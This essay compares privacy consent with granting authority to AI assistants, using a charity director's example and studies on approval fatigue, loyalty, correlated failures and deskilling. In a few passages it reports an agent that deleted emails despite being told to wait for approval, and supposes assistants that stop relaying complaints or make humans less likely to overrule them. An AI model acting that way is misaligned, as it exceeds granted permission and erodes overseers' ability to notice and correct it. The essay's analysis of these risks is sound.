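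If the second user valued her privacy at 3, the platform would gain 2 and the users would lose 3.5 between them, even though both sold their data willingly and for almost nothing. In 2022, Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed more generally that platforms acquire too much data because individuals don't take into account what their data reveals about others. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) summarises their result.

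In Sun's own model, strangers can also gain. A seller can charge 1 or 3 for a product that each customer values at either 1 or 3. Charging 3 earns more than charging 1 only if the chance that the customer values the product at 3 is above one third. Suppose the seller puts that chance at 30% for one woman, then raises it to 40% after getting another firm's record about somebody similar. Her price rises from 1 to 3, though she has never dealt with the firm that shared the record. If the record had instead lowered the estimate from 40% to 30%, her price would have fallen from 3 to 1.

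In this model, the best rule gives each affected person a veto over the use of somebody else's record in setting her price. This works better than a ban or no rule because people would block the uses that hurt them and allow those that help. The conclusion depends on customers knowing which uses would hurt them and which would help. Outside the model, a customer would have to judge records about thousands of strangers, and she would lack the time and knowledge to do so, as Solove describes. The externality disappears under perfect competition, where a seller can't raise a price just because it has learned that someone would pay more.

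### Asking permission for every step

The charity's director can review combinations more easily than Solove's data subject can. Her eight grants form only 28 pairs, and she could think about each pair in an afternoon. She couldn't have done so when she made the first grant, because she didn't know what the others would be, but she can check each new grant against the earlier ones. Foreseeing combinations is much harder for users of agents that connect to thousands of apps.

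An agent that asks before every action also runs into the problem of scale. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which studied Claude Code, the company's AI agent for writing software. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval for everything. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

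The same experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.) Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they stop approving each step in advance and instead intervene when something goes wrong. This is a reasonable reading, and it counts against the idea that people who approve everything have stopped caring. But a turn with no approvals may run longer, which leaves more time for an interruption. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, so the figures don't prove that experience changes anyone.

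Automatic approval replaces hundreds of smaller consents with one. Like accepting every cookie, it solves the problem of scale by giving up on judging requests separately. Separate judgments may have been worth little anyway. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for a single permission but rejected 39% of whole plans. In an experiment with paid testers, the share who refused a plainly dangerous command fell by more than two thirds once they had answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic has since replaced step-by-step approval with an automated check as the default for most subscribers.

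The gap between 3% and 39% reflects more than attention, because most single requests are probably harmless and rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for a better one. Still, the gap suggests that people have more to say about a combined result than about its parts. At the charity, that would mean periodically showing the director all eight grants together and asking whether she still wants the arrangement, rather than asking her about every letter.

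The study of autonomy also shows how hard it is to measure combined effects from outside. Anthropic looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. But it could see the actions only one at a time and says it couldn't reconstruct how they combined. Such a count would miss the charity's duplicate bills, since filing a supplier's statement and paying a small invoice both look minor.

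### What a principal can see

People who give data to a company rarely find out how anyone uses it. They may notice a high price or a refused loan but can't tell whether a profile caused it. The director, however, sees many results of her grants. She reads some of the replies, goes to the meetings and gets complaints when the assistant double-books her. A grant she made in ignorance can become an informed one within a month, which seldom happens with consent to data collection. Programmers who use Claude Code get similar feedback. Their most common reason for interrupting it, in 32% of cases, was to correct it or supply missing technical context.

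This is an advantage for delegation, and it weakens Solove's argument when a grant's mistakes are visible. It helps less with omissions, such as the six applications that never reached the director, or with effects that come from several grants at once. It also depends on people being able to judge the results they see.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give some reason to doubt that assumption. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations between consumers and Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that a conversation could lead someone to believe something false about reality, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, people asked for romantic messages 50 to 100 times or more. The assistant supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions such as waiting three to four hours before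 replying, and the users appeared to send what it wrote. Each request was small, along the lines of "what should I say", but by making so many, the users handed most of a courtship over to the assistant.

The most common kind of severe case, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. If every conversation carried a one-in-a-thousand risk, a person who had 1,000 conversations would have a 63% chance of at least one such case. The actual risk is much lower for most users and higher for a few, because the problems cluster in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

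Sharma and colleagues found that, among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Yet some people who had sent messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Approval at the time is therefore weak evidence that a person will be glad of the result. However, only some users rate conversations, and the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm because they couldn't see what people did afterwards. They also argue that small losses of this kind compound over years, as people end up in situations they wouldn't have chosen. That is plausible, but a study of single conversations can't test it.

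### People who delegate nothing

Even if someone refuses to share her data, others may be able to infer facts about her from what her neighbours share. Delegation affects people who refuse it in a different way, because they still make their own decisions when others delegate. If every other charity in town lets an AI assistant handle its mail, a director who declines still decides what happens to her own charity's mail.

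However, they can put her at a disadvantage if she keeps them. Suppose a foundation awards ten grants a year, and 50 charities each write two applications by hand. If the applications are equally good, each charity can expect 0.2 grants. Ten of the charities then start using AI assistants to write their applications and send in ten each, so the foundation receives 180. A charity that still writes by hand can now expect 0.11 grants, little more than half of what it could before, while one with an assistant can expect 0.56. If the other 40 charities do the same, all 50 are back at 0.2, and the foundation has 500 applications to read and will probably want an AI assistant too.

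No charity in this example did anything wrong or took anything from another. But the directors who held out lost income because of a choice they had no part in, and their eventual consent to delegate would be weak evidence that they wanted to. This is a small-scale example of the competitive pressure behind gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win because they are faster, they could displace people who work without AI, even when the teams' work reflects human values less well.

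Data externalities and delegation externalities thus have similar results. Other people's disclosures make a refusal useless, whereas other people's delegation leaves it effective but puts the person who refuses at a greater disadvantage. A useless refusal is worse for that person, so the privacy argument applies to delegation in a weaker form. As in Sun's model, the effects can also either help or harm other people. If thousands of agents claim refunds whenever a television gets cheaper, a shop might cut its prices for everyone, or it might raise them to recover the cost of the refunds from customers who have no agent.

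The effect is more direct for people who have to deal with someone else's assistant, such as the charity's job applicants. A veto like the one in Sun's model could work for them. The charity could let any applicant ask for a person to read her application. Competitors can't have such a veto, because it would let one charity forbid another to work faster. In *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, the philosopher Daniel Susser observes that a consent decision often involves a social interest, and that individuals then shouldn't be the ones to decide. For the 50 charities, the natural decision-maker is the foundation, which could accept no more than two applications from each.

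### Murky consent

Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024) proposes a way out of the consent dilemma he had described more than a decade earlier. The law treats consent as either present or absent. When present, it has what the philosopher Heidi Hurd calls moral magic, turning "a trespass into a dinner party". Solove argues that most consent in privacy is a fiction and shouldn't have this power. Similarly, the Supreme Court in *Chatrie* refused to treat opting in to Location History as a surrender of privacy. Solove would have the law recognise murky consent, which falls between yes and no and gives a company only a weak and limited licence to use data. Regulators would watch that use closely and could declare the consent invalid at any time.

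A company that relied on murky consent would owe people four duties:

1. to obtain the consent appropriately;
2. not to thwart their reasonable expectations;
3. to be loyal to them;
4. not to expose them to unreasonable risk.

This is less paternalistic than a ban because people could still trade data for a discount, but clicking "agree" would no longer excuse whatever the company did next.

Solove limits his argument to privacy, because consent works differently in other areas of law, and he doesn't extend it to grants of authority. Extending it would mean treating each grant as a narrow licence, with the duties falling on the company that supplies the assistant. The supplier couldn't wear the director down with repeated prompts, or steer her subscriptions towards its business partners. Permission to sort the mail would cover getting letters to the right person, which is what she had in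 mind when she gave it, but not deciding who gets considered for a job.

The fourth duty protects most against accumulation, because it doesn't depend on what anyone expected. Sorting the mail and approving invoices together create a risk that neither creates alone. Under this duty, the supplier would have to build in a separate check on the invoices or decline to combine the two tasks, even if the director had agreed to both. That moves the job of foreseeing dangerous combinations from the director, who sees one office, to the supplier, which sees thousands. It also partly reverses the shift in burdens that Corren describes.

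The proposal fits authority badly in some ways. A company that loses its licence to use data can stop using it, but an assistant's decision has usually affected someone else by the time anyone questions the licence. If the assistant has booked a hall for the annual meeting, the hall's owner should not lose the booking because the director's consent was murky. It would be more sensible to let the booking stand and make the supplier pay for the mistake.

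A weak licence could also backfire. An assistant that is unsure what it is permitted to do may ask the director, and if it asks 50 times a day, she will soon be approving nearly everything. In doubtful cases, the assistant would do better to take the step that is easiest to undo, such as leaving a strange letter in the director's tray, and save its questions for an occasional review of the whole list.

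Much of the director's consent is clear. She asked for help with subscriptions and can see which magazines arrive, so it would be condescending to call her agreement a fiction. But a grant can be clear about its own task and unclear about its effects in combination with other grants. Her consent to sorting the mail justifies that task but does little to justify the assistant's influence over hiring. A rule for grants could give full effect to consent for the named task and treat any derived control as provisional until she has seen it described and accepted it.

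Even this improved consent would come only from the director, not from the job applicants. Barocas and Nissenbaum point to medicine, where patients sign only at the end of a process. Before a researcher can ask anyone to join a risky trial, a review board must find that the likely benefits justify the risks, so some requests never reach a patient. The charity's trustees could likewise agree in advance which permissions the assistant's supplier may ask the director to grant. Before approving each one, they could consider what it would mean for people who will never see the consent screen.

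## Two objections to the comparison: a loyal holder and a revocable grant

Reviewing an assistant's permissions in advance takes time, and there are two reasons to think a charity could skip it. The first is that an assistant that shares its principal's goals will do no harm with its authority, however much it has. The second is that a principal can withdraw a grant of authority at any time, whereas nobody can take back a fact once a data broker has it. Both reasons point to real differences between an AI assistant and a data broker, so either could undermine the comparison.

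### Nothing to hide

The loyalty objection resembles the most common objection to privacy itself. In December 2005 the New York Times revealed that the US National Security Agency was wiretapping Americans without warrants, and the following May USA Today reported that the agency had also obtained phone companies' customer records. Many people said they were unconcerned because they had nothing to hide.

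*“I’ve Got Nothing to Hide” and Other Misunderstandings of Privacy* (Solove, 2007) collects retorts to the nothing-to-hide argument from readers of Solove's blog, such as asking the person making it whether he has curtains. Solove thinks these defeat only a weak form of the argument. In its strongest form, the argument is that surveillance shows a few officials, or perhaps only their computers, some dull facts such as which numbers people dial. Law-abiding people would lose very little by this, and preventing a terrorist attack is worth a great deal.

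Solove replies that this argument rests on a view of privacy as secrecy, which leaves out what combined records can reveal and the helplessness of people who can't see or correct their own files. Officials may also use the records to predict what someone will do, and she can hardly refute a prediction about something she hasn't done yet. Solove calls such harms structural because they change the balance of power between people and an institution. Like pollution, they often build up from many small acts rather than one large one.

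He also objects to weighing privacy against the whole value of security. The government can wiretap almost anyone if a judge approves, so protecting privacy sacrifices only the effectiveness a programme loses when officials have to justify themselves to a judge. The charity's trustees can reason the same way. They are choosing between an assistant with a quarterly check and an assistant without one, so they should weigh the risk against the few hours the check takes, not against everything the assistant does for the charity.

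The loyalty objection is harder to answer than the nothing-to-hide argument, because an assistant's loyalty restrains the assistant, while a citizen's innocence doesn't restrain the agency that holds her records. To answer it, a critic has to explain what is wrong with power that its holder never abuses.

### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit offered an explanation in his 1997 book *Republicanism*, which revived a tradition of political thought going back to ancient Rome. Pettit asks us to imagine a slave whose master is kind and never interferes with him. Pettit thinks this slave is plainly not free, because the master could interfere at any moment and nothing would stop him. The slave has to watch the master's moods and stay in his favour. Pettit calls this condition domination, and he defines freedom as the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference.

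The legal scholar Andrew Roberts applied this view to privacy in 2015. He argued that people who know a lot about someone gain power to interfere in her life, and that this power makes her less free even if they never use it and she never learns of it. If he is right, a secret, unused file is already a harm, which Calo denies.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, think freedom depends on how likely interference is. On their view, a slave whose master will almost certainly leave him alone has lost little freedom to that master's power. They can add that people are able to interfere with each other all the time, since any driver could run over any pedestrian. Pettit can answer that the driver would go to prison and the master would not. The two sides therefore disagree about whether it matters why interference is unlikely. If a master and a driver each have a one in a thousand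 chance of harming someone, Carter and Kramer would treat the two risks alike, while Pettit would say that only the master dominates.

The kindly master does what he wants and happens to be kind, whereas an intent-aligned assistant tries to do what the director wants, and she can dismiss it. Pettit would still ask what keeps it loyal. The company that supplies the assistant can retrain or replace the model overnight. If only the company's goodwill prevents it from changing the assistant for the worse, the director is at the company's mercy, though in a far milder way than a slave is at a master's. She is not at its mercy if she can sue or easily move to a competitor.

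US law currently does little to enforce this loyalty. *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King 2026), gives the example of Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy products from other companies' websites. Amazon doesn't tell customers how the agent weighs its own products against the alternatives, or whether advertising deals affect its recommendations. The brief doesn't show that the agent favours Amazon, only that Amazon would profit if it did and that customers couldn't tell. It recommends that the law treat companies that develop or deploy agents as fiduciaries, who, like lawyers, must act in their clients' best interests. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a bill that would forbid agents to benefit their providers at users' expense, but by August it was still a discussion draft.

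### An unsent letter

American courts have taken a view closer to Calo's than to Pettit's. In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car. The dealer ran a credit check, and the credit agency TransUnion warned that his name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The dealer refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her name. TransUnion had compared only first and last names, and thousands of innocent people share a name with someone on the list.

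Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with such warnings in their files. During the seven months at issue, TransUnion sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them and none on the other 6,332. A jury awarded everyone the same amount, more than $7,300 each, which an appeals court reduced to about $4,900.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that 6,332 people could not sue for damages over inaccurate credit files that TransUnion had not shared with third parties. Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, compared each file to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. He rejected the argument that these people had at least faced a risk, comparing them to a woman who drives home just ahead of a reckless driver, arrives safely and so has no reason to sue. He added that many of the 6,332 would have learned of their injury only when they received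 a cheque compensating them for it.

In dissent, Elena Kagan would have counted a risk of harm as an injury, according to the ABA Journal's *Thomas, liberal justices dissent in SCOTUS standing decision*. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, complain that the Court has largely disabled the private lawsuits that enforce many privacy laws. Citron and Solove (2021), in *Privacy Harms*, explain why a test applied to one person at a time misses accumulated harm. A company's broken promise about data may merely annoy each customer, but hundreds of companies break such promises to millions of people, and no single customer has an injury large enough for a court to recognize.

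On Pettit's view, the 6,332 people were at TransUnion's mercy, since any of them could have lost a car or a loan at the next credit check. The ruling doesn't refute him, because it concerns who may claim money in a federal court and leaves open whether people can lose freedom in other ways. The majority also accepted that someone facing a serious and imminent risk can ask a judge to prevent the harm. So even by the Court's standard, a lack of damage so far is no reason to forgo precautions.

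The letter in the drawer is also a poor comparison for an assistant's authority, because a file can sit unread for years while an assistant that sorts the mail uses its authority every morning. The ruling therefore supports the loyalty objection mainly for grants that nobody has used yet.

### What loyalty doesn't prevent

If the charity's assistant is loyal, its supplier is honest, and the law keeps them both that way, there is no danger that either will misuse the assistant's authority. The assistant can still make mistakes, though, as the one that paid the duplicate bills did while remaining loyal throughout. Genasci Smith and colleagues mention an AI security researcher at Meta who told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for her approval. The agent deleted emails anyway, which it could do without any bad motive.

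According to Chin and colleagues, people need four things to be in control. They need to be able to set goals and change them. They need a working cycle of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, and the parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit their own. Intent alignment meets only the last requirement, so a director with a perfectly loyal assistant may still fail to notice a problem, or have no staff left to deal with it. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. When the assistant misfiled six job applications, the charity lost some control over its hiring, but the assistant gained nothing it could use.

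Loyalty also does nothing about errors that many organisations share. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that if essential institutions depend on the same models, they may fail together. Suppose 50 charities in a town use assistants that each have a 2% chance per year of missing an important tax deadline. On average, one charity a year will miss it. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more charities fail in the same year is about one in 20 million. If all the assistants run on one model and fail together, every charity misses the deadline in one year out of 50, on average. In both cases the average is one missed deadline a year, and every assistant is loyal to its own director. But a local foundation that could lend to one charity facing a tax penalty probably couldn't lend to all 50.

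People may also lose the means to object. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that an AI with a fixed and correctly specified goal of human welfare would have no reason to destroy people, but could have a reason to make them less likely to overrule it, and could do so without hurting anyone. An intent-aligned assistant is safer in this respect, because it will preserve the director's power to overrule it if she wants it to. But she may never have thought about whether she does. If she has told the assistant only to save her time, it may reasonably stop passing on the complaints that would have made her intervene.

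Finally, the assistant is loyal only to the director. It owes the rejected job applicant nothing unless the director cares about her. Greater loyalty could make matters worse for the trustees. Suppose the director has overspent and would rather not discuss it. A secretary drafting the board's agenda might feel uneasy about leaving the subject out and might mention it to the chair, but an assistant that acted only on the director's wishes would always leave it out.

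### Delegation that people can still change

Someone can accept all this and still think delegation is harmless as long as people can revoke it. A patient under general anaesthetic gives a surgical team almost complete control over her body, but nobody would call her disempowered, because she regains control when she wakes up.

Sienicki and Sienicki take a similar position about humanity as a whole. They point out that people who delegate a great deal may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In their account, people are permanently disempowered only when they have lost both meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to restore it. Clark's paper also identifies the danger as the loss of an effective human override. On this view, the charity's trustees should worry less about how many grants the director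 has made than about whether anyone else could do the work, whether another supplier is available, and whether the board would hear of a problem.

That is sound advice about permanent loss, but many harms are done before anyone revises anything. If the director takes hiring back from the assistant in June, that doesn't help the candidate whose application it misfiled in March.

On November 25, 2026, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect people to give decision-making power to superintelligent AI and think that in many cases people should. It also cited earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about entrusting life-critical decisions to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI both argued for keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic.

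Anthropic replied that it trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured giving up human free will. He wanted AI to remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

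In these exchanges, none of the three leaders proposed that people give up the final say, and all three companies offer agents that take over tasks. Amodei's distinction works well for a single task but is harder to apply when tasks accumulate. The charity's assistant only completed tasks, yet it ended up influencing what the board discussed and whom the charity hired.

### Can anyone take back data?

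The revocation objection assumes that disclosure is permanent and delegation isn't. The first assumption is mostly right, because deleting a record doesn't delete the copies other companies hold, the conclusions someone has already drawn from it, or the models trained on it.

One exception came in 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a company with a photo storage app, to delete certain photos and the facial recognition models it had built with users' photos. Computer scientists have also looked for ways to remove a person from a model that take less computation than retraining it from scratch. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method in which a company divides its data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their answers. To remove one person, the company retrains only the model that used her data, which takes about a twentieth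 of the computation. The combined system then no longer depends on her record, though it may still predict her age or income correctly from other people's records.

Some data also loses its value with age. A ten-year-old address is of little use to a burglar, though a date of birth or DNA sequence stays accurate for life. So disclosure is easier to reverse than the objection assumes, but usually only in part, and seldom by the person whose data it is.

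### The cost of taking back a grant

Withdrawing a grant works much better. The director can change a setting, and the assistant immediately stops sorting the mail. But somebody still has to sort it, which takes time and skill.

The time needed depends on how many grants she withdraws together. Suppose each of the eight saves her three hours a week. She could take back any one by working a little late. To take back all eight, she would need 24 hours a week, which she has probably filled with fundraising and visits. This is another form of the aggregation problem, because the whole arrangement can be hard to withdraw even when each grant is easy to withdraw alone. It matters most if she loses confidence in the assistant itself, since she would then want to take back everything at once.

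The best-known evidence about skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which they find at least one. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations from the three months before it arrived with those from AI-free days in the three months after.

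The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. Before they began using the AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%, when working without it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

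This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, so something else may have changed during those months. The records also lacked a reason for more than a third of the examinations, so it is hard to be sure that the two groups of patients were alike. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming the AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was about six per hundred examinations in both periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of such a loss of skills and treated the result as an early signal.

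The Polish doctors also worked with the AI on some days and without it on others, so the study measured their skill while they were still using it. A Norwegian trial comes closer to testing what happens when the AI is withdrawn. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three successive phases. They recorded how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a simpler measure that doesn't require a laboratory test.

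| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after the AI was gone than before it arrived. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that losses like the one in Poland may fade once doctors stop using the AI. This supports the revocation objection, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The AI also hadn't improved their results, so perhaps they never relied on it enough to lose anything. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14.

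In both countries, doctors still did every examination themselves and had help with only one part of it. Someone who has delegated a whole task gets no such practice. The charity's director could probably sort mail again after 18 months, because sorting mail is easy. Shortlisting applicants is harder, and after five years she might be slow at it. Her successor may never have done it. She would then have to learn it from somebody, and by that time few people in similar offices may know how. We can't tell from either study how likely that is.

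### A week without the assistant

If an assistant is loyal to the director and she can rely on whatever keeps it loyal, the number of decisions it makes does not in itself harm her. The loyalty objection therefore defeats any argument that treats a long list of grants like a dossier held by someone hostile. It doesn't answer the worries about honest mistakes, about many organisations failing together, or about applicants and trustees, to whom the assistant owes no loyalty.

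The revocation objection is right that a grant is less permanent than a disclosure, because the director can withdraw it. But withdrawal doesn't undo the harm already done, and withdrawing many grants at once is difficult when staff are out of practice.

To measure that difficulty, the charity's director could switch the assistant off for a week each year and have staff do its work. If the office copes, she can rely on being able to withdraw the grants, and the staff will have had some practice. If invoices pile up and nobody knows how to prepare the board's papers, she will have learned which grants she can no longer easily take back, while she can still switch the assistant on again.
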